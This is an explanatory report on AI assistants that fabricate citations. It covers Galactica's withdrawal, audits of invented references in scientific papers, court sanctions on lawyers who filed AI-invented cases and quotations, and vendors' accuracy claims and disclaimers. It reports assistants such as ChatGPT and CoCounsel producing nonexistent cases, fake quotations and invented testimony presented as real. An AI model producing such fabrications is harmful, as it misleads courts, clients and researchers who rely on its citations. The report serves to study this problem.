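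Proposed rules in two American states would leave the final check of legal citations to people. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a court filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. These duties would apply whichever assistant produced the draft. A legal tool could make them easier to meet by showing the supporting passage beside each claim, so the lawyer can start with one paragraph instead of a whole judgment.

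## Public reaction to AI products launched for scientists

Scientists rely on citations much as lawyers do. In November 2022 Meta launched a language model for scientists that invented references, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. About two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general assistant that also invented references, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The two launches look like a test of whether people judge a product by the role it is advertised for.

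### Galactica's three days

Meta built the language model Galactica to help scientists cope with the volume of new research. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues trained it on 48 million papers, as well as reference works, code and scientific databases. In their paper, *Galactica* (2022), they said they hoped language models would replace search engines as the usual way to reach scientific knowledge, and that the model had helped write the paper, partly by recommending missing citations.

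According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*, Meta advertised Galactica as a model that could summarise academic literature, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that from a short text it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The Algorithmic Bridge's article *Galactica* called this claim simply false.

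Galactica produced references from memory. Taylor and colleagues had put markers around every citation in the training text, so the model learned to predict which paper belonged at that point. They tested the largest version on 1,869 passages from papers, and it named the right reference 36.6% of the time. The best search method they tried found the right paper for 8.2% of the same passages. When they asked Galactica for the paper that introduced a concept, it was right 51.9% of the time in machine learning and 69.1% in other subjects.

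These figures count only right answers, so they don't distinguish wrong but real papers from invented ones. A search engine that misses still returns a real paper, whereas Galactica could invent one, and the researchers did not report how many of its misses were inventions. If every miss counts as an error, naming a paper every time at 36.6% accuracy is justified only if a wrong reference does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Few scientists would accept that. Taylor and colleagues did write that language models need a layer of verification before anyone builds products on them, and that retrieval would probably still be needed for detailed facts.

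Scientists found fabrications in Galactica's output almost at once. Vice reported that it credited real authors with papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and wrote that every answer "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, judged 85% of a Galactica article about himself to be false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Some people also complained that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned no results, probably because of Meta's filters.

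Black's main worry was that text from the demo would slip into real submissions, where it would be hard to detect. He expected that researchers would then receive citations for papers they had never written, and that other authors would copy those citations into their own work. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes".

Meta took the demo down on 17 November but left the models available to researchers. LeCun complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it" and asked, "Happy?" More seriously, he argued that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product, and that it would help scientists as a driving assistant helps a driver, without replacing their own thinking. But a driver can see when the car leaves its lane, while an invented reference looks real until someone searches for it. LeCun also said that Galactica was not meant for the quick trials people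 were posting. Ernest Davis, a fellow professor at New York University, replied that in that case the home page should not invite people to submit a title for an article.

### Why ChatGPT fared better

If the advertised role explains the difference, Galactica's critics should have objected to how Meta promoted the model as well as to its errors, and many did. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested not naming a model after the Encyclopedia Galactica, Isaac Asimov's fictional store of all knowledge, unless it was good enough to trust. The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that Galactica pretended to be "a portal to knowledge". *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) also contrasts Meta's promotion with the model's "abysmal outputs".

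A year later Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, expressed a similar view. She told VentureBeat that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big, and that people had mistaken Galactica, a research project, for a product. She also said it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. If so, the public was harsher on a more accurate model. The launch paper gives her claim about hallucination some support. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Galactica scored 26% and Meta's larger general model, OPT, scored 21%. Both scores are low, and the comparison did not include ChatGPT, which did not yet exist.

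The two launches also differed in other ways. ChatGPT users could question an answer in conversation, while Galactica could turn a title into what looked like a finished article, ready to copy into a manuscript. Academics who tried Galactica for The Conversation thought it dangerous because it used the tone and structure of scientific writing. That style is hard to separate from the advertised role, since a tool for writing papers will produce text that looks like a paper.

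The first users differed too. Scientists tested Galactica on their own fields, where they could recognise an error immediately. Many of ChatGPT's users presumably asked about things they knew less well, or wanted help with a letter or a poem, where there was little to get wrong. A general assistant has many uses that do not depend on accurate references.

Distrust of the maker may also have mattered. Andrew Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, suggested that a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway, and noted that Stability AI had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. Meta had also released its BlenderBot chatbot in August 2022, which made offensive and untrue statements. People criticised BlenderBot even though it was a conversational product, which the role explanation does not easily account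 for.

A lack of warnings does little to explain why Galactica was withdrawn and ChatGPT was not, since users of both were warned. Analytics India Magazine noted that every Galactica result carried the words "Outputs may be unreliable", and the website had a section on limitations. OpenAI admitted in its launch announcement that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers, and said that fixing this would be "challenging". Pineau did regret releasing Galactica without a guide to responsible use.

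The outcomes are also hard to compare. Galactica's reception is known mostly from what experts wrote about it in three days, and ChatGPT's from how many people used it. Experts criticised ChatGPT as well, and nobody knows how many scientists would have used Galactica if Meta had kept it online. Galactica's advertised role probably made the criticism sharper, since so much of it quoted Meta's promises, but the two launches differed in too many other ways to tell how much of the reaction the role caused.

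The criticism of Galactica is consistent with the experiment in which people found an "AI nurse" no more credible than ChatGPT. That experiment measured whether readers believed the advice, while Galactica's critics were judging whether Meta had kept a promise. A specialist label could make people angrier when the product fails without changing how much they trust it.

### A false announcement and a writing tool

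In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrongly announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of such problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, called the post "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reported. His site describes a problem as open if he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

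Galactica had credited real people with papers that did not exist. The papers GPT-5 found were real, though a specialist did not know about them, so its citations would have passed any check. The mathematician Terence Tao considers this kind of literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Weil's mistake was about what the model had achieved, so a lower fabrication rate would not have prevented it. Rules on advertising are better suited to such claims.

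A stronger claim later proved true. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The reaction to Prism, a free program for writing scientific papers that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model, focused on the future. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), published on 27 January, says researchers can use it to draft and revise papers, find relevant literature and manage citations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts New Tool for Scientists in Push for AI Discovery* (2026) described Prism as part of an effort to position ChatGPT as an aide for scientific work.

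Techdirt's *OpenAI's New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace 'Prism' Raises Fears* warned that the tool would make complex fake papers extremely easy to produce. The post quoted an Ars Technica article about researchers who feared it would speed up the flood of low-quality papers. Both articles reported forecasts, and neither measured how often Prism invents references. The fears also went beyond fabrication, since a worthless paper can have an accurate reference list. Prism can search for literature while it writes, so it may invent fewer references than a chatbot working from memory.

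OpenAI could have helped settle this by publishing an error rate, but its launch post for Prism gives none. Meta published citation accuracy for Galactica, although scientists still had to find its fabrications themselves. A useful figure for either product would be the share of its references that do not exist, measured on the kind of writing its users do. OpenAI could also run the same tasks on ChatGPT with the same model, which would show whether Prism fabricates fewer references than the general product.

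### General assistants and false references

When Meta withdrew Galactica, The Decoder doubted that this would solve much, because scientists might use ordinary language models instead, and those could be even less accurate. If that is right, a strict standard limited to products sold for science will miss many of the false references that reach scientific papers.

Later events fit this argument. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, used an AI chat tool to polish a journal commentary. Topaz knew about hallucinations and checked the references, but an editor still found one that the tool had invented, according to an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz then led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The Lancet published the audit as a letter in May 2026.

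Other audits have found similar growth. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all the papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education, including SIGCSE TS, a large annual conference. The table also includes the biomedical figures reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

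| Literature | What the audit counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Papers with a fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 (2023) | 1 in 277 (first seven weeks of 2026) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | Papers with a non-existent reference | 20, or 0.28% (2024) | 275, or 2.59% (2025) |
| SIGCSE TS | Non-existent references | 3 (2025) | 17 (2026) |

The largest estimate of hallucinated references comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint sites, where researchers post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was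 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology site, and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. They estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references would appear in the four collections in 2025.

The two large audits disagree widely about the total number of false references, though the upward trend is much more certain. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. The Topaz audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology, which probably explains part of the gap because a wholly invented paper will often have none. Topaz's team also did not measure how many fabrications its system missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could include some real but obscure works if authors now cite more of those than they used to.

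Neither audit identified the tools authors used. Zhao and colleagues found more false references in papers and fields that showed stronger signs of AI-written text, which suggests that language models are a major cause. Topaz also blames businesses that sell ghostwritten papers, and weak checks at journals. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually takes to reach publication, but that cannot explain the same delay on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer AI research assistants, which search the web and write citations automatically, may have caused the rise. If so, access to search has not been enough to stop models from inventing references.

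Both of Black's predictions have come true. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the scholar Sarah Richardson describes hearing from a journal editor about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of non-existent papers already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The real scientists named in false references tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. These problems arose even though Galactica's demo lasted only three days.

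Hallucinated references may have become less common since then. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* of 28 November 2026 suggested in its headline that they "may be a thing of the past". Models have improved quickly, but the audits described here end by April 2026, so they cannot confirm a decline.

### How journals and conferences respond

Institutions differ in how much fabrication they tolerate. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, examined 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and confirmed at least 100 hallucinated citations in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. The NeurIPS board was fairly relaxed about this. In a statement to Goldman (2026), reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, it said that incorrect references did not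 necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author might only have asked a model to format a citation.

Others have been much stricter. ICLR, another AI conference, treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects the papers without review. The organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent literature in over 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected them all. ACL said this was necessary to protect the scholarly record, and later added that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

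Authors who post unchecked AI output on arXiv risk a year's suspension. The site's scientific director says this requires "incontrovertible evidence", and CERN Courier (2026) lists hallucinated references among the examples. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references passed arXiv's earlier moderation. Journals caught an even smaller share, as 85.3% of the false references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions.

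The Lancet's journals automatically screen submissions for references that do not appear in databases. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor, told 林 (2026), in *追问"幽灵文献" 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journals reject papers with inappropriate hallucinated citations, even after accepting them. She added that current tools can't always recognise realistic hallucinated citations.

The Chinese engineering journal 科学技术与工程 has one of the harshest rules. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that the journal retracts published papers containing fabricated references and bars all their authors for three to five years, or permanently in serious cases. The journal's definition of fabrication also covers deliberately citing real sources for claims they don't support, which Zhao and colleagues believe is more common than citing invented ones.

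Strict penalties for fabricated references require reliable checks. Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 of the papers that Sakai and colleagues examined, but they confirmed a non-existent reference in only 295. A conference that penalized every flagged paper would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Even among papers with four or more suspicious references, about a quarter had no non-existent ones. ACL had people check every flagged citation before it rejected a paper.

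Software can also miss fabrications. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references in four of them. Nine of the references were in papers from which an earlier version of the audit had extracted no citations.

Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties for another reason. An author can copy a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI, so they would rather give authors tools to check their papers before submission. ACL, by contrast, holds authors responsible whether a person or a model invented the reference, so an author who used a general chatbot would face the same rejection as one who used a product sold for science. These penalties fall on authors, not on the companies that make the assistants, and few authors have faced any. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the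 affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

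## Court sanctions for fabricated citations

Courts, like ACL, hold the person who submits a document responsible for its references. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court promises that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. A judge can sanction anyone who breaks that promise, including a party without a lawyer. Courts also have inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, and appeals courts have a separate rule for disciplining lawyers. These rules are older than language models and do not distinguish between the tools a signer uses.

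### Mata v. Avianca

The first case to make fabricated citations widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such cases, the plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal case law and used ChatGPT for research. ChatGPT invented at least six decisions, with quotations. Shin (2023) reported in *Humiliated lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting ChatGPT hallucinations in court* that Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had assumed ChatGPT was "like, a super search engine".

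When the airline and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The ABA Journal reports that Schwartz prepared the affidavit for a colleague, LoDuca, to file, and that it attributed the excerpts to an unnamed "online database."

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every real judge named on an invented opinion. He fined them more for bad faith than for the original mistake, because the lawyers never withdrew the false filing. Above the Law (2023) quotes his view that leaving it uncorrected amounted to arguing it again. He added that invented opinions can harm people outside the case, such as the judges named as their authors and the parties falsely accused in them.

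A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations, even if a colleague did the research. In *Lexos v. Overstock* (2026), the District of Kansas found that all five of one side's lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated authorities, though only one had used ChatGPT for the research. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that two signed without reading the documents, and that another read them but did not check the citations, despite having found a citation error in an earlier brief. The judge spared the fifth from further sanctions because his superiors had told him not to review the substance. In an earlier case against Walmart, two lawyers who said they had little to do with a brief paid $1,000 each for signing it, according to The Washington Times (2025).

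OpenAI had not sold ChatGPT as a legal research tool, but Schwartz had assumed it could do the job. A lawyer who had paid for a product made for legal research might seem to have a better excuse.

### What Charlotin's database counts

At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions. Charlotin had identified 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Between May and October, the total rose by about five a day, though some of the added decisions may be older.

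Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill AI counted 885 such entries and 587 involving lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) independently found a similar split, with self-represented litigants accounting for about 60% of the 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June. The share is higher in Canada. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 decisions that flagged non-existent cases, and self-represented litigants had submitted them in 87.

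The database has a field for the AI tool, but courts seldom establish which tool a party used. The table compares Vaquill AI's count with an earlier one from *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, for which Pfefferkorn read the court orders behind the entries.

| American entries involving lawyers | Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | Vaquill AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 114 | 587 |
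| Entries that name a tool | 34 | 117 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | about 57 |
| Products sold to lawyers | about 11 | about 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 6 |

In both counts, ChatGPT appears in about half of the entries that name a tool, and products sold to lawyers appear in roughly a third. We can't tell from these counts which kind of product is safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each. If lawyers used ChatGPT and legal products equally often, ChatGPT would have about 1.6 times as many entries per filing, but if they used ChatGPT five times as often, the legal products would have about three times as many.

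The entries also leave out fabrications that nobody noticed, and many record no punishment. An earlier analysis by Social Science Space found that about 28% of incidents ended in a warning and 19% in a fine. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 have a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Some of the dollar figures include the other side's legal fees.

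The database clearly shows that most lawyers who get caught work at small firms. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Such firms may struggle to pay for a full legal database, as Schwartz's firm apparently did. So price as well as marketing may lead a lawyer to use a general chatbot for legal research.

### Products sold to lawyers

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used a specialist product. Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for John Farris, who was appealing a sentencing increase for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. Howe's main brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw.

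The judges found three quotations that did not appear in their cited sources. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. It quoted another case, *Anthony*, as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but that defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court and that CoCounsel had written the first draft. Howe then worked on it for six hours without properly checking the authorities. The firm had bought CoCounsel in August 2025, and this was the first time Howe had used it this way for an appeal. The Sixth Circuit replied that lawyers should understand how a tool can go wrong before they use it, even if it comes from "trusted legal technology providers". It cited tests by Magesh and colleagues that had found frequent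 errors in earlier legal products. It also held that citing real cases did not excuse Howe, because the quotations and arguments were still false.

The court did not fine Howe, but it removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. A new lawyer had to write new briefs, which delayed Farris's appeal. The judges gave Howe credit for his candid answers and 40-year career without discipline, but not for choosing a product made for lawyers.

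In an American case that Charlotin describes in an article for LLRX, another lawyer relied more directly on a product's advertising, quoting LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations. The lawyer told the court that relying on Lexis+ AI was reasonable given its reputation and "its explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered the lawyer to inform the bar. Charlotin does not give the judge's reasons, so the promise may have reduced the fine, but $3,500 is slightly above the median fine.

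Judges have a practical reason to be wary of this excuse, because they usually depend on the lawyer to say which tool produced the error. If using a legal product reduced the penalty, any lawyer who had used a free chatbot would have a reason to blame a legal product instead. In a case reported by the news site Spill, a lawyer blamed "AI-driven features" of LexisNexis but never said which features or how they had produced false citations, and the court was not persuaded.

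Courts elsewhere have also blamed the person who files the document. CEB (2025), a legal publisher, describes a Canadian judge's decision about a lawyer whose written argument contained fabricated cases. The judge faulted the lawyer for signing and using the document without making sure that the cases were authentic and supported the argument, not for using AI to help draft it. The judge dismissed contempt proceedings against her, citing her regret and the steps she had described to prevent further errors. In the Poole insurance case, according to Charlotin's entry, the English tribunal criticised the freeholder's side for relying on unchecked AI research but imposed no professional sanction.

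### Candour after the error

A lawyer's response after a court finds the error seems to matter more than which tool produced it. One example is the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). The appeal was about sanctions that a lower court had imposed on a lawyer for suing without investigating the client's claims. Heather Hersh, from the same firm, filed a reply brief in which the judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements.

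Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the judges asked which versions, she named several free legal websites as well as Casetext and vLex. The judges looked up each cited case on the websites that publish summaries but did not find the false quotations. They noted that Casetext and vLex are generative AI products, and that Hersh's first answer was misleading if those products had produced the quotations. When asked directly, Hersh admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, a claim the judges did not believe.

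A court fined a lawyer $2,500 over fabricated quotations and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The court never determined whether a product sold to lawyers had produced the quotations, and its decision did not depend on that.

The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *LNU v. Blanche*. It suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, the law firm Steptoe reports. According to Vaquill AI, it also fined them $2,500 each and said lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their brief. The largest penalty in the database for an American lawyer, about $110,000 in fines and fees, also involved a cover-up. The lawyers in that Oregon case deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law the citations had supported. The judge called the case "a notorious outlier in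 both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

Fines are hard to compare with other sanctions. Howe was candid and wasn't fined, but losing the fee and the case may have cost more than Hersh's $2,500 fine. Still, the judges in each of these decisions discussed the lawyer's honesty when they explained the sanction.

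### Checking by tool and by task

The American Bar Association gives more weight to which tool a lawyer uses. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises lawyers on the ethics of using generative AI (GAI). As Vaquill AI quotes it, the amount of checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". On a natural reading, a lawyer could check a reliable legal product less thoroughly than a general chatbot, but the opinion gives no error rate at which less checking becomes acceptable.

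The Sixth Circuit cited the same opinion in *Farris*, but told lawyers to check the accuracy of every citation they present to it. The two positions are compatible if the amount of checking can vary for some tasks but not for court citations. A lawyer who asks an assistant for possible lines of argument can discard the bad ones before anyone else sees them. But a citation in a filing reaches a judge and an opponent who may rely on it.

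The task also determines what the lawyer has to check. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reported that ChatGPT had invented police testimony. To catch this, the lawyer needed to compare the brief with the trial record, since looking up cases in a legal database would not have exposed it.

A rough calculation shows why a lawyer might want to check less than a court would. Suppose that looking up a citation takes $25 worth of the lawyer's time, and that a false citation costs the lawyer $3,000 if the court notices it. Looking it up saves the lawyer money if more than one citation in 120 is both false and noticed. At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, with courts noticing half of the false citations, the figure is about one in 30, so checking clearly pays. With a legal product that invented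 only one case in 500, checking would not pay even if courts noticed every error. (The $3,000 is the median for a whole case, so it overstates the cost to the lawyer of a single false citation.)

But a false citation also harms people other than the lawyer. The other side has to search for cases that don't exist, and the court has to investigate. Clients may suffer most. Fortune (2026) describes an appeal that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed because of a lawyer's conduct. If a false citation did $15,000 of harm in all, checking would be worthwhile whenever more than one citation in 600 was false, and the better product would no longer be exempt from checking. These amounts are made up, but they show how letting lawyers decide how much to check could lead to too little checking.

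At least one court distinguishes between AI products. Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge* describes a standing order in a federal court in North Carolina that bars AI from legal research, except for the AI features of Westlaw, Lexis, FastCase and Bloomberg. Lawyers must still check every citation. Howe's use of CoCounsel would presumably have complied with the ban but not with the duty to check. Under this order, a product's advertised role affects whether a lawyer may use it for research, but not whether the lawyer must check its citations.

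### Do sanctions give makers a reason to change?

None of these decisions required anything of the company that made the tool. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit sent its opinion to two chief judges and the Kentucky bar, but not to Thomson Reuters, which made the tool. Charlotin joked in LLRX that the lawyer fined $3,500 had presumably cancelled his subscription, and one lost customer may be the maker's only direct loss from a sanction.

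A maker could still lose business if courts often named its product, because law firms would hear of it. But about 80% of the American entries involving lawyers don't list a tool, so buyers can't use the database to compare products. Judges could easily improve the records by asking which product and version a lawyer had used. The Sixth Circuit did part of this when it asked Howe whether he had used generative AI. The answers would not give an error rate without figures for total use, but buyers would worry about a product that kept appearing.

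Sanctions can help sell legal products. LexisNexis' *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, whose text also appeared in Fortune, recounts the Oregon penalty and a ruling that a defendant had lost attorney-client privilege by preparing his case with a general chatbot. In Fortune (2025), a LexisNexis executive predicted that lawyers would lose their licences over AI use, and suggested that Lexis+ AI might be the answer. That product's assurance of accuracy did not protect the lawyer fined $3,500. Fear of sanctions gives lawyers a reason to buy whatever looks safer, so makers benefit from a product's reputation as well as its accuracy.

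The same fear could also increase demand for products that make checking easier, for example by showing the supporting passage beside each claim. A maker would have to build a citation lookup only once, while thousands of lawyers now must check citations by hand.

Legal publishers have changed how they handle fabricated cases in their databases. Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to the *Mata* decision, and UNC Law Library reports that both Westlaw and Lexis at first included the opinion's full text and linked its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications, and Westlaw on 797. These changes help keep invented cases out of the material that research tools search.

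It is unclear how well sanctions deter even the people who receive them. Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* describes a lawyer who had already paid $2,500 for fake citations. Some judges have turned to harsher penalties. According to Steptoe, the judge in a Mississippi fee dispute removed all four lawyers because both sides had cited invented cases, and barred two of them from the district for two years. Incidents of fabricated citations have kept rising, but so has the use of AI, and without a count of AI-assisted filings nobody can tell whether lawyers have become more careful.

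Makers of general chatbots have still less to fear from these penalties. Court filings are a tiny part of ChatGPT's use, and many of the self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database received only a warning. The threat of a sanction also can't deter people who don't know that assistants invent cases. Ontario requires parties to certify that the cases they cite are authentic, but Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation checker, argues that a litigant without legal training will sign in good faith because the cases look real. Pressure on the makers would have to come from something other than sanctions, such as the lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life has brought against OpenAI.

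## Advertising claims, disclaimers and consumer-protection law

Courts punish people who cite invented cases in their filings, while the companies that make AI assistants are legally responsible mostly for what they say about their products. American consumer law judges a product against its advertising, so the role an assistant is advertised for can affect its maker's duties. It barely affects the duties of a lawyer who uses the assistant.

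### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

For his LLRX article, Charlotin searched archived web pages for legal technology companies' promises about hallucinations. He expected that the companies had once guaranteed there would be none and had later backed away. Several had, though others had been careful from the start.

| Product | Early claim | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI | "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" (2024) | The company retitled the same post, which now offers "Trustworthy" citations |
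| Casetext's CoCounsel | It "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'" | Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, spoke of reducing hallucinations and told users to verify everything |
| vLex's Vincent AI | "only real cases and materials are referenced" (until mid-2024) | "Trust but verify" |
| CourtAid | "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination" (2023) | Later marketing seems not to repeat the claim |
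| UnlikelyAI | "Hallucination-free" (2025) | The company dropped the phrase |

Some of these promises were much broader than others. The vLex promise covered only whether cases exist, so an assistant could cite the real *Rakusen* for the opposite of its holding without breaking it. The same citation would arguably break Casetext's promise, which covered every fact in the answer. LexisNexis limited its promise to citations with links and wrote in the same post that "our promise is not perfection".

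Harvey, one of the earliest companies in the field, appears never to have made such a claim. Charlotin found that it had promised only a lower hallucination rate in a new version and had published a benchmark on the subject in October 2024. A published rate, unlike a slogan, lets buyers compare a product with its rivals.

A company can adopt the phrase "trust but verify" without improving its model, because the phrase doesn't specify how often the model invents things. It encourages lawyers to check the output, and an invented case does less harm when they do, but it also encourages them to trust the output. Charlotin quotes a lawyer who filed hallucinated material after using Eve, a drafting assistant whose website used the phrase. According to the lawyer, the vendor gave several presentations to the firm and assured staff in training sessions that safeguards would minimise hallucinations.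 Web archives don't record training sessions, and Charlotin thinks salespeople probably made more optimistic claims than those on the websites.

Old advertising claims also sometimes stay online. LexisNexis removed the "hallucination-free" paragraph from its American post but left it on its Australian site. In February 2025 vLex still contrasted Vincent with "general-purpose AI tools prone to hallucination". That sentence contains no guarantee, but a reader could easily infer one.

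### Copilot's terms

Microsoft had the opposite problem, because it promised less in its terms than in its marketing. In April 2026 people on social media noticed the "entertainment purposes" clause in Copilot's consumer terms, and Microsoft dismissed the clause as "legacy language". ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* supports part of that explanation, since versions of the terms going back to 2023 had used similar words. But Microsoft kept the phrase when it rewrote the terms in October 2025 to make them "clearer and simpler".

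ITPro reports that xAI and OpenAI also tell users not to rely on output as their only source of truth or as professional advice, and that Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate". With these warnings, the companies admit that a serious product can fail. Microsoft went further in its clause and gave its product a different purpose, for which an invented court case might hardly count as a fault.

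Under the same terms, Microsoft makes no warranty of any kind about Copilot, and users must check its answers before acting on them. Users also agree to cover losses Microsoft suffers because of how they use or share the responses. For people in the United States, a separate agreement sends disputes to arbitration and rules out class actions. A person who lost money over an invented case would probably have to pursue Microsoft alone, outside the courts, for a sum too small to interest most lawyers.

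According to Office Watch, Microsoft's Product Terms and a data protection addendum, rather than the consumer terms, govern business customers' use of Copilot. It is hard for an ordinary buyer to tell which terms apply, because the consumer terms also cover conversations with Copilot "through other Microsoft apps and websites", though ordinarily not in Microsoft 365 Copilot apps.

Microsoft's reply may have weakened the clause as a defence. The company said the clause no longer reflected how people use Copilot, so someone complaining about an invented case could quote the reply as evidence that Microsoft knew people used Copilot for other purposes.

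### How American deception law works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC explained how it decides whether an advertisement is deceptive. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

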